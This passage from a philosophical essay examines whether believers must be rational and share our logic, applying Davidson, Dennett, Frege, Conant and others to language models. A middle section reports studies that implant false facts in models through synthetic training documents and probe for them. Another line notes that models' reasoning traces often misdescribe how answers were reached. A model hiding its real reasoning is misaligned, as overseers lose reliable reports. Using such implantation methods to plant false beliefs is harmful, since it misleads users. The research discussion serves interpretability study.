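This shows that an interpreter could never have good grounds for calling an agent mostly irrational. Davidson needs a further premise to conclude that a mostly irrational agent has no beliefs, namely that an interpreter could find every belief an agent has. A critic can reject this premise and say that the agent has beliefs that nobody will ever identify.

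Daniel Dennett's intentional stance leads to a similar view through prediction. An observer works out what a system ought to believe, given its surroundings and history, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and across many situations, and that no further fact is needed.

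Predictions that assume an agent is rational fail when it behaves irrationally. The philosopher Stephen Stich challenged Dennett with the case of a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents instead of 13. Dennett was willing to say that there may be no exact answer to what the boy believes about the sum at the point where he goes wrong. The boy still has beliefs about coins, customers and lemonade, because assuming he is rational predicts his behaviour well in dealing with them.

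David Lewis restated Davidson's problem in 1974 and gave the interpreter more information. As Chalmers explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, whereas Lewis's starts with all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including what happens inside his head, and has to "solve for the rest". This difference matters for machines because only Lewis's interpreter could distinguish a program that calculates its answers from one that looks up the same answers.

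In a passage quoted in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024), Lewis gives his own version of the principle of charity: we should credit Karl, the person we are interpreting, even with the errors that we would have made with his evidence and training. This is sensible for Karl, who is human. It is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody knows what errors a person would make after reading much of the internet and having no physical experience of the world.

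### How much rationality is enough?

Having beliefs can't require perfect rationality, because people have beliefs and are not perfectly rational. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read a description of a woman named Linda. Most of them judged that she was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

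Christopher Cherniak argued in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality* that even an excellent machine would fall short of perfect rationality. Suppose it tested 138 beliefs, far fewer than most people have, for consistency by going through every combination of true and false. The number of combinations, 2^138, has 42 digits. Even if the machine checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton, it would need longer than the age of the universe.

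Cherniak therefore proposed the weaker requirement that a believer must draw some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences that would obviously be useful to it. A thing that drew none would only be storing sentences. Stich described a woman close to this lower limit, Mrs T, who had lost much of her memory. When asked about President McKinley, she would reply that he was assassinated, but she could not say whether he was dead. Most people hesitate to say that she believed he was assassinated.

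Stich thought such cases show that charity measures only how similar someone is to their interpreter. In his view, when we say that Kurt believes it is raining, we mean that Kurt is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "it is raining". The less Kurt's reasoning resembles ours, the worse our sentences fit his states, until we can no longer say what he believes, even though his mind might still be working very well. An interpreter from another planet would place that limit somewhere else.

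One might reply that charity requires good reasoning rather than human reasoning. A machine that never made the mistake about Linda would be less like us than one that did, yet its beliefs would be no harder to identify. But Stich could answer that we share the machine's standard of reasoning and don't always meet it, so we are still judging it by its similarity to us. This answer is hard to refute, because we can't assess a mind's reasoning without using standards that we accept.

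If Stich is right, "every believer" means something like "every mind we can describe in our own terms". A claim about all believers would then leave out the strangest minds, and people who ask about universal persuasion are often most worried about those.

### The robot that goes to the pharmacy

Suppose a household robot runs errands for a woman called Ruth. It accepts that today is a public holiday and that if today is a public holiday, the pharmacy is shut. It has already concluded from the holiday that the bank is shut, that Ruth's son has no school and that the buses are running on their Sunday timetable. It draws inferences of this form everywhere else. But it denies that the pharmacy is shut and sets off to collect her prescription. Ruth points out both premises and the rule that leads from them to the conclusion. The robot agrees with everything she says but still goes to the pharmacy.

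Someone following Davidson would first look for a reading on which the robot makes sense. Perhaps it means something else by "if", but it uses the word as Ruth does in thousands of other inferences, and this reading would leave all of those unexplained. Perhaps it has heard that the pharmacy is making an exception today, but Ruth asks and it hasn't. The most charitable reading of the robot as a whole therefore attributes one mistake to it. Davidson accepted that people can be irrational in particular cases. In the 1980s he suggested that a mind may have partly separate compartments, so that a belief in one need not have its usual effect in another.

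The other philosophers would not deny that the robot has beliefs either. It easily meets Cherniak's requirement. Dennett's strategy can be used to predict nearly everything the robot does except this trip. Lewis's interpreter could open the robot up and look for the fault.

A more serious objection is that accepting an "if" sentence consists partly in being ready to draw the conclusion. On this view, the robot doesn't accept that if today is a holiday, the pharmacy is shut. It only says so, as Mrs T said that McKinley was assassinated. This objection would be convincing if the robot only repeated the sentence. But if it has also arranged next month's errands so that it never visits the pharmacy on a holiday, it is relying on the connection in its planning, which is good evidence that it accepts the premise.

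Someone could insist that a believer accepts an "if" sentence only if it always draws the conclusion. As with the strictest standard of sanity, agreement would be guaranteed only by definition, which wouldn't help Ruth. The robot would still be on its way to the pharmacy, and she would have to say that it had never accepted one of the premises.

The principle of charity limits how many good inferences a believer can reject, but not which ones. Suppose there are 100 believers and 100 good arguments, and each believer rejects exactly one argument, different from the one any other believer rejects. Every believer then accepts 99 per cent of the arguments, but there is no argument that they all accept. So if someone copies a believer and alters the copy to reject a single argument, the copy will usually still be a believer.

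If the robot refused such conclusions nine times out of ten, Ruth would lose her reason for thinking that it meant "if" by "if". So when she knows that something has beliefs, she can expect it to accept most simple arguments, though she can't be sure that it will accept any particular one.

### Looking inside a language model

Lewis's interpreter was imaginary, because nobody has complete knowledge of a brain, but the developers of a language model can read every number inside it. Chalmers proposes that researchers use this access to find the model's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. He calls this propositional interpretability.

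He argues that finding a model's concepts is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents a war, researchers need to know whether it predicts the war or wants it. His long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they arise. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

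Chalmers reviews the current methods and finds that each is only partly successful. In one study, researchers edited a network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The network then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which looks like using a belief. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower". Reasoning traces are easier to read because they are already in sentences, but they are often inaccurate descriptions of what led to the answer.

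He also tries not to make the project depend on whether models have minds. He is willing to speak of "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat might have, since in some sense it represents the current temperature and aims at another. However, he keeps one condition on rationality, which is much weaker than Davidson's. A system with beliefs and desires should tend to do what it believes will bring about what it desires.

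Some critics think it is pointless to look for beliefs in a language model because it only predicts the next word. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this kind of argument the etiological strategy. The critic explains the model's behaviour by its training or mechanism, then concludes either that beliefs are not needed to explain that behaviour or that a thing with such a history could not have them.

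Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the two explanations may not compete. We can explain why someone opened an umbrella by citing her neurons or her belief that it was raining, and few people think the neurons rule out the belief. Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is also a small exercise in logic. The explanation "it predicts the next word" would fit any output, so it doesn't help anyone foresee which problems a model will solve.

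Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a model might track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. They compare this to human evolution. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, but humans track the truth in some areas because it helps them leave descendants.

These replies answer anyone who wants to rule out beliefs in models in advance, but they do not show that any model has beliefs. They are also weaker for some other mental states, such as experience. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on human descriptions of experience may fully explain why a model describes experiences of its own.

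### Four standards for a belief

Economists can find out what a person believes by offering her money for accurate forecasts. This doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning something in the model that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what it writes.

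Researchers usually look for something like a belief in a model with a probe, a small separate program that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether a sentence is true. But a probe may detect something that is only correlated with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether it has found anything like a belief, and a representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

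| Standard | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things that the model ought to know | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together logically and stay the same when the wording changes | It marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false |
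| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject | Their method works for cities but not for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it in producing text | Researchers reverse the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry", and this never affects the model's advice about rain |

Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria of accuracy and coherence apply Davidson's principle of charity to a machine's internal states, and they say that they drew on him. They add that accuracy matters only for suitable questions. For example, an interpreter of a foreign speaker would start with whether there are chairs in the room rather than with monetary policy.

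Accuracy alone is too low a standard. Azaria and Mitchell had built probes that classified simple statements of common fact as true or false with more than 80 per cent accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is about chance, even when the probes were trained on some negated sentences. The probes had apparently detected something that coincided with truth only in sentences without "not".

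Herrmann and Levinstein justify uniformity differently. They admit that a model could track the truth piecemeal, and that they want uniformity mainly because investigators could not otherwise extend their methods to new subjects. A model that fails this standard is harder to interpret, but that is a poor reason to say it has no beliefs.

### Do the marks of truth stay put?

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested coherence across different wordings. They altered true and false statements by adding typos, rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a poor score could not simply be the result of training a probe on different wording. A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing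 would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

For one version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the probes scored at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording. The scores fell as the wording became less like ordinary text, as they did in every model family tested. The fall was about four times as steep for exam questions as for the simple statements, and it also occurred on questions that the model had answered correctly. If the internal difference between true and false fades when someone misspells a sentence, the model's assessment of that sentence can't be very stable. But a person would also be less sure about a badly misspelled sentence in odd word order, and without a human comparison it is hard to say how much the result counts against the model having beliefs.

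Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to uniformity in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, they found a pattern of internal activity that separated right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. They chose one that still did so when the prompt told the model to give the opposite of every true answer, because otherwise the pattern might only have tracked what the model was about to say.

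They then fed the model a pre-written conversation in which it discussed its own consciousness. The pattern still worked fairly well for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through space. For questions about the model's own experience, the pattern reversed, so that answers on the "factual" side moved to the "non-factual" side and vice versa. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a representation is not uniform if researchers have to read it backwards for some subjects.

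Another explanation is that the pattern kept its meaning and the model's beliefs changed. Lampinen and colleagues examined this using a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The reading went back and forth as the model took each part. A person can also argue both sides of a question, but we wouldn't expect her beliefs to change with every speech. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role, and they prefer this description to one based on belief. They tried only a few conversations, and their method could not show whether the model uses the pattern to produce its answers.

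Each character in the script might be consistent enough to interpret, while the model that produces both of them is not. An interpreter would then have to decide whose beliefs she was looking for, a problem Davidson did not have with Kurt.

### Planting a false fact

Another way to study belief is to give a model a new belief and see what it does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a model with 70 billion weights. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F). In their most successful method, another model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the false fact as true, and the researchers trained the first model on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they put the false fact in the model's instructions instead.

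The next tasks depended on the fact but didn't mention it. In one, the model had to write a program for a smart oven, and in another it had to estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. These tasks come closest to testing use, but they show only that the fact affects what the model writes. Herrmann and Levinstein wanted to know whether a model uses a particular internal representation. Both methods did well on these tasks, so use alone can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is playing along.

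The methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the models. They told each model that it had learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the false fact for four turns. The models that had only received instructions often gave up the false fact, while those trained on documents mostly kept it. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one reasoning trace, a model trained on the cake story wrote that 350 °F was common advice but still chose 450 °F.

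The training worked less well for facts that contradicted basic science. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law failed to be coherent here, because it used the law to solve physics problems but could identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. The researchers also trained probes to tell planted falsehoods from truths in a smaller model. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including three of the five about events before the model's original training cutoff.

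Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to argument as a sign of deep belief, which is reasonable because people also defend what they really believe. But the claims planted in the models were false and the arguments against them were good, so a model scored higher if good arguments failed to move it. On this test, being open to persuasion about a claim can count against believing it.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a single model believe whatever false fact they placed in a special part of its prompt. They trained it on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact before each document, and then tested it on facts it had never seen. An answer counted as belief if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt. Before training, 9 per cent of answers to simple questions met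 this standard. The share rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and to 86 per cent after 10,000.

This too is mainly a test of use, and Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if it believes. When a user pushed back, their model backed down more readily than models trained on a single fact. Rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt raised the scores further, but they warn that these scores are harder to trust because they had trained the model on what they were measuring. Even if these states are beliefs, the researchers produced them by editing one line rather than by persuading the model.

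### When does a failure count against belief?

A critic might point to the misspelled sentences or the inverse cube law and conclude that the models have no beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy. They accept it in principle but think critics apply it too quickly.

Like Millière and Rathkopf, they point out that a failure can have an incidental cause. A model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. People also have odd failures. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs about the Bible.

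It is also hard to decide which features are essential to belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe, and on some psychological theories this discomfort is part of what a belief is. On those theories, a model that felt nothing would have no beliefs, even if it reasoned well.

Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither the robustness strategy nor the etiological strategy is a conclusive argument against minds in language models. They defend "modest inflationism", the view that people may attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to a model in an undemanding sense, unless there is evidence against doing so, but should be more cautious about consciousness. In this undemanding sense, a belief is an internal state that represents something as being so and affects behaviour as beliefs usually do.

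They also treat how widely people talk about models in this way as some evidence of what "belief" means. This is the weakest part of their case, because fluent text encourages such talk whatever is happening inside the model. But the undemanding sense of belief can be defended without this evidence. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on documents are good candidates for having such beliefs, at least about plausible matters such as oven temperatures, since the planted facts affected their programs, estimates and arguments. In this sense, a model can believe that bakers use 450 °F and keep believing it through four turns of sound objections.

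## Could a thinker reject our rules of logic?

Ruth's robot rejected one conclusion about the pharmacy but used modus ponens everywhere else, so it was easy to keep treating it as a believer. A thinker that rejected modus ponens itself, or all our rules of logic, would be a stranger case. Philosophers disagree about whether such a thinker could exist, and some doubt that the question makes sense.

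### The Tortoise's notebook

Hallquist compared his imaginary mind without modus ponens to the Tortoise in Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue from 1895. Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise, who offers him a small piece of Euclid:

- (A) Two things that each equal a third thing equal each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle each equal a third thing.
- (Z) These two sides equal each other.

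The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat him as a reader who accepts A and B but does not accept that Z follows, and to force him, by logic alone, to accept Z. Achilles responds by asking him to accept another statement:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts C as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook. Achilles says that the Tortoise must now accept Z, because if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. But this is a new "if" statement, and a reader might fail to see that it is true, so the Tortoise has Achilles write it down as D. The Tortoise accepts D too, but still does not accept Z. Achilles protests that logic will force him to, and the Tortoise has him write down this further step as E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles is still writing. They have reached step 1,001, and the Tortoise expects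 several million more.

Each new premise is the claim that the earlier premises are enough to establish Z. The Tortoise accepts this claim but adds it to the list of premises, and then wants assurance that the longer list is enough. If he always waits for the next assurance, he will never accept Z.

In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise accepts A and B, the premises of an argument about a triangle, but not its conclusion, Z. Achilles then asks him to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise had no good reason to wait for C before accepting Z. If Z follows from A and B, they were enough and C adds nothing. If Z does not follow from them, C is false and he should have rejected it. Accepting A and B commits him to Z because, whatever the triangle is like, anyone who accepts A and B but denies Z is wrong about at least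 one of the three. But Achilles wrongly assumes that this commitment will force the Tortoise to believe Z. People often accept the premises of a valid argument and never notice the conclusion, or notice it and give up a premise instead.

According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to a puzzle he published the year before. The dialogue is now a classic, and most readers take its lesson to be that accepting a premise differs from being disposed to infer. Inferring is something a reasoner does with her premises, and she can keep adding premises for ever without doing it. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, wrote that learning to infer "is learning to do something".

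Gottlob Frege, who founded modern logic, made the same distinction in his own work. James Conant (1991) notes in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* that Frege wrote his axioms in a special notation but his rules of inference in ordinary prose. Frege thought the rules were the basis of the system and so could not be formulas within it.

### A mind already in motion

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Created Already In Motion*, used the dialogue to explain why an argument can't give a mind the ability to follow arguments. He pictured a mind as having a pool of beliefs. Putting "X" and "if X then Y" into the pool does not add "Y" unless the mind has a process that adds it whenever it finds the other two. Yudkowsky called this process a "dynamic", something that physically happens in the mind rather than a sentence the mind stores. A rock has no such process, so giving it more premises would never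 get it to Y. He concluded that a mind must start with some dynamics that no argument supplied.

He made the same point about action with an invented word, "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that a toddler is on the train tracks and that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. It won't act unless it also has a dynamic that sends plans labelled "fuzzle" to whatever controls its movements. Telling it that acting on such plans is fuzzle would be like giving the Tortoise another premise. Even a proof that minds with this dynamic are more fuzzle would have no effect unless the mind already tended to replace its own code with code it believed to be more fuzzle.

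Ari, a reader, objected in the comment *I think this just begs the question* that the regress would start again, because the mind would need a second dynamic telling it to run the first, and a third telling it to run the second. The reply was that dynamics act rather than give instructions. This is a good answer, because a mind doesn't need to believe that it should add Y to its pool of beliefs in order to do so, just as the spring in a mousetrap doesn't need an instruction to obey the laws of mechanics.

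Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show which dynamics a mind must start with. Ari pointed out that some computers can program themselves and others can't, whatever program anyone gives them. A machine of the first kind might acquire modus ponens from a written instruction. Suppose it carries out any procedure in its rule book, and someone adds the line "when the pool contains X and 'if X then Y', add Y". The machine starts to use modus ponens, but only because it already followed the book. This would hardly be persuasion, since the machine would have adopted a bad rule just as readily.

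A bad rule would also lead a mind to draw conclusions. Suppose a machine concludes that it rained from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet", and reasons this way about everything. It has a dynamic, but its conclusion could be false, because someone may have washed the street. Another commenter complained that having to start somewhere doesn't mean one has started in the right place. Yudkowsky explains why nobody could argue the Tortoise into inferring Z, but not why our way of inferring is better than the machine's.

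### Frege's new kind of madness

A logical alien is a hypothetical thinker whose laws of thought contradict ours. It differs from us more than the Tortoise does, who only lacks a rule. Frege discussed such beings in the introduction to *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), where he attacked philosophers who treated the laws of logic as laws of psychology. On their view, the law that every object is identical with itself describes how humans can't help thinking. Beings with different minds might think otherwise, and then our laws would hold for us and theirs for them.

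Frege said that if we found beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours, we would have found a "hitherto unknown type of madness". He also wanted to ask whether they or we were right. His opponents could not ask this, because they recognised no standard beyond what each group takes to be true. They could not even call their own theory true, and could say only that people like them were unable to doubt it.

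When Frege calls these beings mad, he seems to grant that they are possible, since someone must exist to be mad. Conant, however, thinks Frege was trying to find some sense in his opponents' words, and that the nearest he could come was the idea of disturbed thinking, which is familiar and is not a rival logic.

Conant finds a dilemma in Frege's discussion. Suppose that an alien makes a sound which we translate as "this stone is not identical with itself". If we say that it disagrees with us, we must take its "not" to rule out what we assert, which already assumes that it follows some of our logic. If it would also say "this stone is identical with itself", without changing its mind or seeing any difficulty, we have lost our reason for translating anything it said as "not". If we instead say only that its sounds differ from ours, then, Conant says, the alien and we no more disagree than two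 cows that moo differently.

This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to have met a logical alien. It resembles Davidson's principle of charity, and Conant says Davidson took up the underlying idea. Both leave room for a critic to answer that some being thinks by laws that contradict ours, even though nobody could ever tell.

Conant would ask what the critic has said. On Frege's account, we judge by first grasping a thought and then accepting it as true or rejecting it as false. To reject the claim that some beings think illogically, we would have to grasp it. But if illogical thinking is not thinking at all, there is no thought to grasp, only words that seem to express one. Frege called these apparent thoughts "mock thoughts" and compared them to stage thunder, which is not a kind of thunder.

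The same problem affects anyone who denies that there could be logical aliens. If "there are logical aliens" expresses no thought, adding "it is impossible that" does not produce one. Conant finds this conclusion in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, and compares the discussion to an onion, which has nothing in the middle once every layer is peeled away. He avoids saying that logic prevents us from thinking in a certain way, because that would suggest that there is such a way of thinking.

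### Can we think about what is impossible?

*The Logical Alien* (2020), edited by Sofia Miguens, reprints Conant's paper with eight replies and his responses to them. Several of the replies are about what earlier philosophers believed, which matters to the argument because Conant builds his case from their views.

Adrian Moore's reply is about René Descartes, who wrote that God could have made contradictories true together. Descartes admitted that we cannot comprehend this, but he thought we could still know it, just as we can touch a mountain but not put our arms around it. Conant takes Descartes to mean that the laws of logic are necessary only for minds like those God gave us. According to Nicola Spinelli's review, *The Logical Alien*, Moore argues that such remarks are aberrations from Descartes's official view. If so, one of the best-known defenders of the idea that logic could have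 been different never properly held it. The idea might still be right, but its defenders would need to explain what we know if we cannot comprehend it.

Peter Sullivan's chapter, *Varieties of Alien Thought*, is about Frege. Conant had argued that Frege was inconsistent, because he regarded the laws of logic both as conditions of any thinking and as truths about everything. If we can judge these laws to be true, it seems we should also be able to understand their denials, and then an alien could believe those denials. Spinelli says that Sullivan finds Frege more Kantian than people usually think. Kant held that we cannot use the understanding at all without the rules of logic. The closer Frege is to Kant, the less he concedes, when he speaks of madness, that such an alien is possible.

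Barry Stroud also doubts Conant's reading of Frege, but he asks more generally whether anything could explain a necessary truth. Conant quotes a good reason for doubt from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who points out that we must already use logic to explain anything. An explanation of why modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood would have to draw conclusions from premises, and the Tortoise could refuse to accept any step. Stroud's doubt counts against the view that our minds explain the laws of logic, but it leaves open whether there could be minds that break them.

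The most serious difficulty concerns Conant's claim that we can't think about what is logically impossible. Spinelli traces this claim to the assumption that grasping a thought means grasping how the world would have to be for it to be true and how it would have to be for it to be false. Nobody can say how the world would have to be for a contradiction to be true, so on this assumption a contradiction expresses no thought.

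The philosopher Edmund Husserl rejected this. He distinguished a string of words with no meaning, such as "but or home", from an absurd but meaningful phrase, such as "round square". We can't see or imagine round squares, but we can wonder whether any exist and explain why none do. Spinelli argues that we can think about logical aliens in the same way, and conclude that they are impossible. Charles Travis's chapter, which Spinelli considers the most important of the critical essays, apparently draws on Frege and Wittgenstein to make a similar point.

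Mathematics supports Husserl. The usual textbook proof that there is no largest prime begins by supposing that there is one. Mathematicians reason from that supposition for several steps before reaching a contradiction, which would be hard to explain if the supposition had no content. Conant could answer that mathematicians know how to reason with "prime" and "largest", but that nobody has given "illogical thought" a comparable use. Yet in his dilemma, Conant himself uses our logic to draw consequences from the supposition that there are logical aliens. It seems better to accept the dilemma and say that logical aliens are impossible, or at least that we could never identify one, than to say that the question has no content.

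### The people who sell wood by the area it covers

Wittgenstein returned to Frege's beings in his later work. As Rosanna Wannberg describes the example in *Penser comme un Autre*, he imagined a tribe who sell piles of wood at a price based on the area of ground each pile covers, whatever its height, and who are unmoved by any correction or objection.

Suppose they charge ten coins per square metre. A pile two metres long, two metres wide and two metres high covers four square metres, so a visitor buys it for 40 coins. He restacks it to a height of one metre. It now covers eight square metres, and he sells it back for 80 coins without adding a log. He explains the trick, and they calmly reply that there is more wood now.

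The people who price wood by the ground a pile covers make inferences like ours, even though they seem to have a different logic. They believe that if a pile covers more ground, it costs more. They see that this pile covers more ground and conclude that it costs more, which is modus ponens. Perhaps their word for "more" means what we mean by "wider". Or perhaps the price is a custom, as when a car park charges the same for a motorcycle as for a van. If no explanation of this kind fits, and they don't mind losing all their money to visitors, we may start to wonder whether they are selling wood at all.

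The example therefore gives Conant some support. The better we understand the tribe, the less alien their logic looks, and if we can't understand them, we have no basis for saying what their logic is. In *The Logical Alien*, her English review of the same volume, Wannberg reports that Conant thinks philosophers design such figures to share no standard with us, so that we can conclude nothing about how they think.

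Wannberg, a clinical psychologist, regrets that the volume never tests its claims against real people who are hard to understand. She mentions psychiatric patients whose speech can seem like pure nonsense, and others who seem to reason from "mad" premises. Someone in the second group might believe that her neighbours are poisoning her tap water and therefore drink only from sealed bottles. This patient reasons correctly from a false premise, so she is not a logical alien, and an argument with her about the water might fail without any error in her logic. The first group is a harder case, and Wannberg doubts that logic alone can decide whether the gap between these patients and the people around them is permanent.

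### One rule or all of them

Some logicians reject one of our rules of logic. Intuitionists, for example, reject the law of excluded middle, which says that for any statement, either it or its negation is true. A classical mathematician will say that the decimal expansion of pi either contains a thousand sevens in a row or does not, but an intuitionist will not say this until somebody can prove one or the other. Spinelli observes that neither side seriously thinks the other has stopped thinking logically. The two sides share many laws, including the law of non-contradiction, and can explain to each other exactly where they disagree.

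In 1985 the philosopher Vann McGee challenged even modus ponens, with a counterexample based on the American presidential election of 1980. Polls had put Ronald Reagan, a Republican, well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, far behind in third place. A voter could reasonably believe both that a Republican would win and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. By modus ponens, she should conclude that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But it was much more reasonable to think that if Reagan didn't win, Carter would. Many philosophers dispute McGee's account, but he was obviously thinking when he wrote it, and he still accepted modus ponens in simpler cases, such as the pharmacy example.

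A person who rejects one rule of logic can use the others to say what she has rejected and why. Someone who rejected every rule could not do this, or even disagree with us, if Conant's dilemma is right.

A thinker may also accept a rule and break it. In *Logical and Moral Aliens within Us*, G. Anthony Bruno separates an occasional logical mistake from a total violation of the laws of thought. Kant's readers disagree about how to describe the mistake. Some take his laws of logic to be norms, which tell us how we ought to think and which we sometimes break. Others take them to be constitutive, so that nothing that violates them counts as thought. The second reading easily rules out logical aliens, but it oddly implies that a student who makes a logical error in an exam has not had a genuine thought. The first reading is more plausible for the student. It can also rule out total violation, if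 a being that never followed any of the laws would give us no reason to say that they applied to it.

Putnam tried to find a law of logic that no thinker could rationally give up. He had once believed that science might overturn any law of logic, as it had overturned the geometrical principle that nobody can return to her starting point by travelling in a straight line. He later proposed an exception, the principle that not every statement is both true and false. Conant quotes him as allowing that some causal process might change our minds even about this. A blow to the head might do it, for example, but no rational argument could, because arguments depend on such laws.

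Putnam's principle that not every statement is both true and false may be the best candidate for something that every thinker accepts. It is also extremely weak, since two people who accept it could disagree about everything else they discuss. Putnam came to think that the question of whether we could revise such a principle has no clear sense, a view that Conant develops.

### A machine that never applies modus ponens

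Suppose Ruth buys a second robot, and its maker tells her that it never applies modus ponens. She should ask whether it reaches the same conclusions another way. It might list the four combinations: (1) holiday and pharmacy shut, (2) holiday and pharmacy open, (3) no holiday and pharmacy shut, (4) no holiday and pharmacy open. "If today is a holiday, the pharmacy is shut" rules out 2, and "Today is a holiday" rules out 3 and 4. Only 1 is left, so the robot stays at home. Ruth can argue with this machine as well as with anyone, and using its different procedure as grounds to deny that it reasons would be mechanistic chauvinism, in Millière and Rathkopf's sense.

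Now suppose that the robot never reaches such conclusions by any route. It stores both sentences about the holiday, but together they have no effect on anything it says or does. On Yudkowsky's account, Ruth can't argue it into making the inference. An engineer could install the missing dynamic, but that would be altering the robot, not persuading it. Unlike a rock, the robot may still respond to other kinds of argument. It may infer from "the bank and the pharmacy are shut" that the pharmacy is shut, and Ruth can then keep it at home by telling it that both are shut.

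The philosophers Frege attacked would say that the robot and Ruth each have their own laws of thought. Frege would reply that the pharmacy is shut and that the robot should have concluded this from what it accepted.

Conant's dilemma suggests that Ruth should look again at what the robot accepted. It never draws a conclusion from its "if" sentences, so she has little reason to translate the word as "if". If the word doesn't mean "if", the robot has not rejected modus ponens, because it has no word or thought to which the rule applies. Its other sentences may still express beliefs. But if it also draws no conclusions from sentences with "and", and treats sentences with "not" as compatible with the ones they seem to deny, she will lose her reasons for translating those words too. If it follows none of our rules, Conant would say that Ruth can't point to anything that is a mind, so she hasn't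 found one that resists all argument. Someone who sides with Husserl could say outright that such a thinker is impossible.

Most of these philosophers could therefore agree that every thinker follows some logic that we would recognise. This agreement is of limited use to Ruth, because a machine can run errands without thinking. If the maker has programmed each trip separately, the robot may collect her prescriptions reliably for years and then go out on a public holiday because nobody programmed it to stay in. She will not be able to persuade it to stay, whether or not she calls it a thinker.

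## When does shared evidence force agreement?

Two agents can share every rule of logic and still expect different things. They can deduce that a barrel containing only red balls will not produce a white one, but not what will come out of a barrel they have only begun to explore. For that they need probabilities and a way to revise them as evidence arrives. Mathematicians have proved that agents who revise in the same way and see the same evidence must end up agreeing under certain conditions, but an agent could easily fail to meet those conditions.

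### What Bayes's rule leaves open

The standard method for revising probabilities is Bayes's rule. For a hypothesis H and some evidence E, it says:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability that the agent gives H before it sees E. P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if H were true. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior, the probability that the agent should give H once it has seen E. The rule is often easier to use with odds. The agent multiplies its prior odds on H by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. The two spam filters both multiplied their odds by 100 when they saw the word "lottery", but they ended at 99 per cent and 9 per cent because they started from different priors, which Bayes's rule does not set.

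Yudkowsky gives another example in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. An agent draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel and estimates the probability that the next is red. It uses Laplace's rule of succession, (reds + 1)/(draws + 2), and gets 5/7. This rule follows from a prior on which every proportion of red balls is equally likely. Another mind sees the same five balls, obeys Bayes's rule just as strictly and gets 2/7. Yudkowsky does not specify its prior, but it could be certain that the barrel began with six red balls and six white ones, which would leave two red balls among the remaining seven.

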